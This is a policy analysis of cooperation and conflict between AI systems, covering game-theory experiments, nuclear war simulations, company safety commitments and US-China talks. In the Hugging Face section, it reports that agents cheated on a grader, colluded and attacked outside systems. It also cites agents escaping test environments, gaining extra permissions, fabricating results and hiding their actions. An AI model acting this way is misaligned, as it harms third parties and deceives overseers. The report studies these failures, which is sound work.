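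Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, each played every other model and itself five times per game. Cooperative models cooperated less than usual when their partner tended to defect. So mixing models can end cooperation that would have survived between copies of the same model. But the cause is one player's tendency to defect rather than a clash between two reasonable ideas of fairness, and two copies of GPT-5 Nano would presumably do just as badly.

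The study has some weaknesses. The nine frontier models never played one another. They met only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and only once in each condition. The 71.5% for Claude Opus and the 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano therefore come from games against different opponents. GPT-5 Nano defects against everyone, so this hardly matters for its score, but it matters for a model that copies its partner. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, because the frontier versions of Claude cooperated about 70% of the time and the cheaper ones about 40%. Some of that gap may come from the opponents. (The trial counts don't add up either. The paper gives 54,560 trials for the games among the sixteen models and 51,906 for the whole study.)

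The changes from one version to the next may matter more for an agreement between developers. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, covering nearly 32,000 decisions by earlier models, had described Google's Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as highly cooperative. Those descriptions would soon have misled anyone who used them to choose a negotiating partner. Two developers could test their systems together and find that they cooperate, but that result might not hold once either developer releases a new version.

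*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mixed and same-model pairs more directly, using four models and ten repeats of each condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. When any of them played the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, the small model defected and the larger one responded in kind, so both ended up defecting.

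The same four models also played the concert game. When they answered directly, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that favored the player in the first seat, whichever model that was. That outcome was also listed first in the prompt, so the models may just have picked the first option. Either way, they shared a habit, which is all the concert game requires. Two of the four, labeled Q-72B and Q-32B, seem to be different sizes of one model, so the result is weaker evidence about models from rival companies.

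The rules of the game can matter more than who built the models. *CoopEval* (2026) tested every possible match-up among its models, and all the models defected throughout in plain social dilemmas, where each player gains by taking advantage of the others. Affonso's models probably cooperated more because they knew they would meet the same partner for ten rounds. *CoopEval* then added arrangements meant to support cooperation, some of which worked much better than others in mixed groups. Developers choosing a common arrangement would therefore need to test it on the mix of models that will use it.

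AI agents also have mixed success at managing shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents fish a lake, graze a pasture or limit pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Better reasoning may not fix this. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies the same kind of overuse, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

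Copies of the same AI system may cooperate more readily than separately built systems, because an agent facing its copy may reason that the copy will cooperate only if it does too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told pairs of agents how closely their answers on a benchmark matched, and reports that such signals can induce cooperation. If this holds up, each developer's systems might favor one another, and tests that use only copies would overstate how well the systems cooperate with those from other developers.

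### Negotiations

A developer working alone can find and fix a model that plays selfishly in a prisoner's dilemma. Torges is more worried about bargaining, but so far language models have mostly reached deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models acted as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They reached agreement easily but had much more trouble finding the agreements that created the most value or divided it evenly.

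Affonso's results support the same conclusion. In one of the games, each player names the share of a prize it wants, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than the whole. Against other models, average claims in the negotiation games ranged from 32% to 51%, and cooperative models did not claim less than uncooperative ones. Two claims of that size usually add up to no more than the whole prize, though individual pairs can exceed it even when the averages do not.

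One reason may be that models default to equal shares. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that divided shared resources between projects with different needs. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount, and in nearly half of those rounds they missed a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often and GPT-5 Mini least. The agents could have asked each other what they needed, but they split the resources equally instead.

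An equal split wastes value but avoids a fight. It would help less in the river dispute, where the two sides mean different things by equality. None of these experiments puts models from rival developers in such a dispute, so the central prediction remains untested on current models.

Today's models may also reach deals because they concede readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, but by making concessions and proposing terms the other side was likely to accept. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but failed to use that knowledge to get better terms. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers.

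Customers will not want to pay for a negotiator like that. If opening offers decide the result, a company can do better by having its agent start with an extreme demand, and its competitors can do the same. The current rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once developers train their agents to win.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) ran 1,080 negotiations between simulated drivers, and 330 of them, about 31%, ended without agreement. Agents with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. The failures came from the objectives the researchers assigned, and the same model could either reach agreement or fail to. A developer could prevent some of these failures by not letting customers make its agents that aggressive, but it would lose those customers to a competitor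 that allowed it.

Greater capability might help AI systems avoid conflict. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts without knowing everything about the other side. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that were worse for their own side than no deal. This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's expectation that very intelligent systems will often find ways to cooperate, at least when the dispute is about money and neither side objects in principle to the other's terms.

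### Simulated nuclear crises

Models behave much less gently in simulated wars. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, a single language model ran all eight invented countries in each simulation. Hammond and colleagues report that all five models tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Some countries built up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Because each simulation used only one model, incompatible training can't explain the result.

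*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that side that this was an accident.

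| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a slightly lower choice to the top of the scale. At least one side reached the "tactical use" level in 95% of the games.

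Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. The failure to settle is a bargaining failure in Fearon's sense if the fictional states would have preferred a settlement. But Payne's game always had a winner, so a model may have had nothing to gain by settling early.

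Games between different models did not clearly go worse than games between copies of the same model. All 18 games between different models reached the "tactical use" level, as did two of the three games between copies. When Claude played itself, it escalated to nuclear use on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going past signaling. Three games between copies are far too few for a comparison. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 300 games of each kind to tell a 20% failure rate from a 30% one.

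Time pressure had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing in open-ended scenarios, but went past the level of a strategic nuclear threat in those with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and won 75% of those with deadlines. A side that expects to lose when time runs out has a reason to gamble beforehand, which resembles the commitment problem that could lead a country falling behind in AI to attack. However, each deadline was part of a particular scenario, whose other features may have contributed.

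The prompts encouraged boldness. Some included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for unpredictability and a taste for risk. The scoring also makes the results sound worse than they were. Payne counts every action at 450 or above on the scale as "tactical use", but that range includes a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final warning (950), so a model that only made threats could count as having used nuclear weapons.

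*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to Payne's study, though it asked different questions and doesn't replicate the design. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. No model recommended actual use in more than 2% of its answers.

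These rates look much lower than Payne's, but Jensen and colleagues count individual answers, while Payne counts games in which a model crossed a given threshold at least once. A model with a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn would do so at least once in 79% of 15-turn games (1 − 0.9¹⁵), and Payne's games averaged about 15 turns. Real turns aren't independent, since one side's escalation provokes the other, but repetition alone could account for much of the difference.

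The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A government that asked such a model for advice once would not know whether it had received the model's usual answer. On average, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy, which the study can't separate from bias.

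Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most deals begin with a conditional offer, so a test without that option may understate how readily the models would bargain.

Neither study included human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a 2024 war game between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. But we can't tell from a model's choice in a game what an official would do after reading its advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The simulations are more useful as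 a warning to militaries that might let models filter intelligence or draft options, because officials can only choose among the options they are shown.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents doing harm as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store and began using it to exchange messages.

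About 1,200 agents found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they thought the program that graded them would also check how they got those answers, and they wanted to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading program worked. Early accounts said they were after the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up a check on how the agents got their answers, so the effort was unnecessary.

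The agents organized themselves well. One divided the work into projects and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others adopted signals for holding or stopping work. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. By comparison, the models in *CoopEval* did not cooperate in a plain social dilemma. METR cautions that some messages were missing and that, because the records were so large, it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

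OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion to two OpenAI models, mainly one used only for internal research. The agents also targeted OpenAI's infrastructure and used other organizations' publicly exposed credentials.

In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the agents colluded. The attack did not result from a bargaining failure, because the agents had no dispute with Hugging Face, asked it for nothing and gave it no chance to offer terms. They also had little to dispute among themselves, since a general way of fooling the grader would have helped all of them. A common fairness rule for negotiations would not have prevented the attack, but better isolation of the agents, closer monitoring and a test without impossible tasks might have.

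Every agent in the attack belonged to OpenAI, so it also isn't evidence of how agents from rival companies would treat one another. It does show that a large group of agents can find a common purpose within hours and without instructions. If Hugging Face had defended itself with agents that were free to strike back, OpenAI's internal cheating problem could have become a fight between the two companies.

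Other developers have had related problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR study, from May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. According to METR, Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. These are failures of control within a company, so each company can start fixing them without an agreement with the others. The companies may need outside pressure to do so thoroughly, and METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations.

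### The Flash Crash of 2010

Simpler programs have already escalated against each other in real use. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. In a joint investigation, US securities and futures regulators found that a mutual fund company had begun selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures through a program that set its pace by how much others were trading, regardless of price.

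High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The seller's program responded to the heavy trading by selling faster, which pushed the price down further. The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. US prosecutors later said that a London trader's fake orders had also contributed.

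Hammond and colleagues list the crash under network effects and destabilizing dynamics and do not count it as conflict. The programs were not in a dispute or negotiating. The crash still resembles AI conflict in one respect. Each program followed a rule that made sense on its own, and the damage came from the combination, so testing a single program would probably not have revealed the problem.

For the pause in trading to work, the firms only had to trade on an exchange that could stop everyone at once. They did not have to agree on a fair price or reveal how their programs worked. AI agents that negotiate by email or probe each other's networks have no such exchange, so somebody would have to build the pause into the agents or the services they use. In a military crisis, neither side could stop the other's systems, so a pause would have to be part of an agreement between them.

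### What developers can fix alone

Most of these failures would occur even without a rival developer's model. GPT-5 Nano defects against every partner, Claude escalated against itself in Payne's crisis simulation, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while interacting only with each other. A developer could look for all of these failures by testing groups of its own agents, but Hammond and colleagues say developers still test their systems in isolation. The evidence therefore most strongly supports better safety work inside each company, as long as that work includes testing agents in groups.

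The evidence for testing different companies' models together is narrower. A developer that tested its cooperative model only with copies of that model would miss that it falls into mutual defection with a selfish partner. Joint tests with rivals' models would catch this. Results from last year's models may not hold for this year's, and repeating the tests for each major release would catch any changes. Developers could run these tests without agreeing on what is fair.

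The case for a common bargaining rule still rests mostly on theory and on the small agents that Stastny and colleagues trained. None of the experiments with current models shows two of them refusing a deal because each followed a different reasonable principle. That is only mildly reassuring, because the models conceded easily and were negotiating for points. The question will matter more as customers start paying for tougher negotiators.

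Making agents more cooperative also has a downside. An agent that gives up something for its partner in a negotiation is doing what its developer wants, but some of OpenAI's agents risked their own scores for a group that was cheating. This is a reason to check for collusion as well as conflict in joint tests.

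## Can companies' commitments to one another hold?

Rival companies that test their systems together have to trust each other to run the tests honestly and act on the results. In the autumn of 2026, several leading developers made public promises about safety, first at the White House and then in Paris, but neither set is legally binding.

A company that breaks a promise to other developers loses something only if others find out. Suppose it saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard, with a 20% chance of being caught. Skipping the safeguard pays unless discovery would cost the company more than $50 million (10/0.2) in lost customers, lawsuits or retaliation by rivals. Outside inspectors could make the promise much more reliable by raising the chance of discovery to 80%, since any loss above $12.5 million would then be enough to deter the company. They would not deter it if discovery cost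 less than that.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of controls they agreed to. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

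The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). For now the Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

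The Accord's signatories promised one another very little. They declared each company responsible for "its own technology," set no penalty for a company that neglects its controls, and did not promise to show one another their auditors' findings. The heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed after lobbying Trump against a self-regulatory body in August, which suggests that they did not expect the Accord to constrain them much. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

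Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes a White House meeting with leading AI companies in early August. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models that month but declined to publish it. A company that has not seen the framework can't tell whether its rivals are following it.

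The board committees could be more than a formality. OpenAI already has a safety committee, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked to delay a model and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning for stronger oversight of OpenAI, calls this encouraging in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) but notes that little is known about when and why the committee stepped in. The group also sees the events around the Hugging Face attack as a sign that oversight may still be too weak.

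### The Paris Call

On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the list of signatories published by the Canadian prime minister's office. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

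The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out. Nor did SpaceXAI or Nvidia, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, but their countries are not on the list. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* does count Japan among the first supporters.)

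The Paris commitments are broader than those in the Accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating models, covering malicious use and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, using a standard format. They also promise to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers agree to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build ways to shut those systems down. Governments agree to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

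A public repository would help developers check on each other by comparing their rivals' results with their own. The early warnings could help even more, because a quick explanation after one company's agents attack another's systems might keep the victim from treating a malfunction as sabotage. But a company has little reason to report an embarrassing incident if its rivals stay silent about theirs, and nobody has set a penalty for silence. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the statement's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

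### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic came closer to keeping that promise.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had provided six METR evaluators with company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may still share architecture details when the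 stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish freely but see less than METR does. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

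The redactions can still leave outsiders with little evidence. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment on October 20 and one on automated research on November 5. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day as the second review, METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Rivals can't check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

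OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied the program to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz gives the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Organization | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
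| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

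Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others, that it expects to deepen its relationships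 with the assessors over time, and that the industry has no standard for such evaluations yet.

Mowshowitz considers the work valuable but far short of what Altman promised. He points out that none of the four will do an evaluator's main job, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for promises between companies, because a rival deciding whether to keep an agreement needs to know whether OpenAI is keeping it, and a study of one training run will not show that.

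METR now works inside two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing either's secrets. That would be difficult at present because METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, and it has much less access at OpenAI. The companies would have to agree on a few questions for METR to answer about both, such as whether each had completed an agreed set of tests before release.

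### What competition law allows

A company can slow its own work at any time, as Anthropic did with its 14-day waiting period, but an agreement among competitors to slow down raises legal problems.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Anyone who wins a private lawsuit can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of defeat in court can deter a company from making an agreement.

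Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear may deter useful cooperation even where it is legally unfounded. He lists several ways for developers to work together, from sharing incident reports to pausing development after a model crosses a safety threshold. The table applies ordinary competition rules to the main ones, and adds a shared bargaining rule of the kind Torges proposes:

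| Cooperation | Main legal concern | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods and incident reports | Companies might also reveal prices or release plans | Low if they share only safety information |
| Testing one another's models | A tester might learn about a rival's unreleased products | Low for released models, higher for others |
| Common safety standards | Large companies might write rules that small ones cannot meet | Moderate, and lower if anyone can take part |
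| A joint system | The partners might stop competing | Low for a research model, high for their main products |
| A shared bargaining rule | Agents might use it to fix prices | Low if it covers only threats and attacks, high if it covers sales |
| An agreed pause or speed limit | The agreement limits output | High |

The shared bargaining rule has to be narrow. If competing companies told their sales agents to split every gain equally with the customer, they would help set prices. A promise that their agents will not answer a suspected hack with another hack would have little effect on prices.

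An agreement among AI companies to slow development could violate US antitrust law even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies defending an agreement to slow down would be making much the same claim. An agreement to pause briefly after a failed safety test might be easier to defend, because it is narrower and has a specific purpose.

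Official approval may not protect companies either. In a 1940 case against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, the Court said that tacit approval from government officials would not have made the scheme legal. The White House Accord therefore gives companies a reason to meet but doesn't exempt them from competition law. The Justice Department can send companies a letter in advance saying it doesn't plan to sue over a particular arrangement, but the letter would not stop private lawsuits like the one four consumers have brought over the alleged deal to slow AI development.

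US agencies used to offer more guidance. In guidelines from 2000, which Felstead quotes, they recognized that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but they withdrew the guidelines in 2024. That same year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. Amodei still wanted the government's help with this in September 2026, which suggests that companies had not received the assurance they needed.

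Felstead wants new guidance and a law modeled on existing protections for joint research. Under one existing law, courts must weigh the benefits of a research venture, and companies that register one in advance owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. A similar law would suit shared safety research better than a speed limit on AI development. The safest way to set a speed limit is through Congress, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Courts also generally protect competitors who lobby for a law together, so developers can jointly ask Congress for a limit that they might not be allowed to adopt by private agreement. Amodei proposed roughly this in November.

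### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Most routine cooperation carries less risk of breaking these rules. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members, as of Felstead's paper, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research and, under a voluntary arrangement announced in March 2025, its members share information. Felstead says few details of how the arrangement works are public.

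He thinks the Forum is useful for agreeing on general principles, speaking jointly about policy and sharing some information, but deeper technical work and binding commitments require companies to deal with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together directly in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. This is good evidence that competitors can test each other's products, but they tested each model separately and did not test how the two companies' models would settle a dispute with each other.

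The Forum also lacks some of the companies whose cooperation matters most. SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any Chinese developer. If the members adopted a standard for how agents should treat each other, it would have no effect on an agent from a company that hadn't agreed to it.

### When a government punishes a company's own limits

The US government has also penalized a company for trying to limit how customers use its models. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work.

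In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

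The government's concern is serious, because an army that plans around an AI system needs to know that the supplier won't change how the system behaves during a war. But the same argument could apply to almost any safeguard that a developer builds into a model and can later adjust. For example, if two developers agreed that their systems would never carry out a threat without human approval, a defense ministry might see this as a weakness that an adversary could exploit, and treat either developer as unreliable for having accepted it.

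A company can't prevent a use of AI it objects to by refusing alone if a competitor will supply the same service. Developers could agree to refuse together, but courts have sometimes treated a joint refusal to deal with a customer as an illegal boycott. Companies could avoid both problems if a law or treaty set the limit.

Governments can also push companies toward caution. In June, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control," according to ITPro. Unlike a voluntary promise, such a lawsuit can make carelessness expensive.

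### What the promises cover when systems meet

The promises deal mostly with the relationship between a company and its own models. Some also apply when one company's system encounters another's:

| Event | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems without anyone intending it | Controls to prevent it | Warnings to others and a way to shut the agents down |
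| A person uses a model to attack another company | Monitoring of cybersecurity risks | Evaluations that cover malicious use |
| Two companies' agents keep retaliating against each other | Covered only as unintended hacking | Warnings and shutdown might apply |
| Two agents fail to reach a deal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Two companies' agents collude against their users | No specific rule | No specific rule |

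Of these promises, the clause on unintended hacking comes closest to a rule about how one company's systems should treat another's. It addresses a real problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments. But it would not apply if a government ordered a system to attack a rival's, and it would not help in the river dispute, where neither system hacked anything.

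The embedded evaluators' assessments have a similar gap. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI covers whether a model would undermine its developer, and METR's covers misbehavior during training. A model could pass both and still refuse every reasonable offer from another company's agent.

Companies could fill part of the gap without agreeing on what is fair. At the meetings they promised under the Accord, they could agree to run their agents against one another before each major release and have METR or another evaluator publish how often the agents failed to reach a deal. They could also agree on a signal that makes both companies' agents stop for a few minutes when a dispute begins to escalate, much as the exchange stopped trading during the Flash Crash. The signal would need safeguards, because a company that could halt a rival's agents at will might do so to win customers.

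## Can agreements between states hold?

A company that breaks a safety promise can be taken to court, but no court can force the United States or China to keep an agreement. An agreement between them therefore lasts only as long as both governments prefer keeping it to breaking it. Some agreements need little enforcement. If two navies agree that their ships will turn right when they meet head-on, neither gains by turning left. A limit on AI development is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because either country could gain by secretly exceeding it. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to limit development.

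### What the two governments have put in writing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

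After the Geneva talks, more than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had involved frontier systems. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. In Manhattan on September 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the dialogue during that week's trade talks.

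At the Washington summit of September 23–25, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) uses almost the same wording as the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits." China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* notes that American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum.

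The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The name matters little, but the White House can evidently say Xi agreed to more than Beijing will confirm.

This happened again, on a more important subject, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne. The US broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement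 released after the talks included this agreement.

| Commitment | China in writing | US in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
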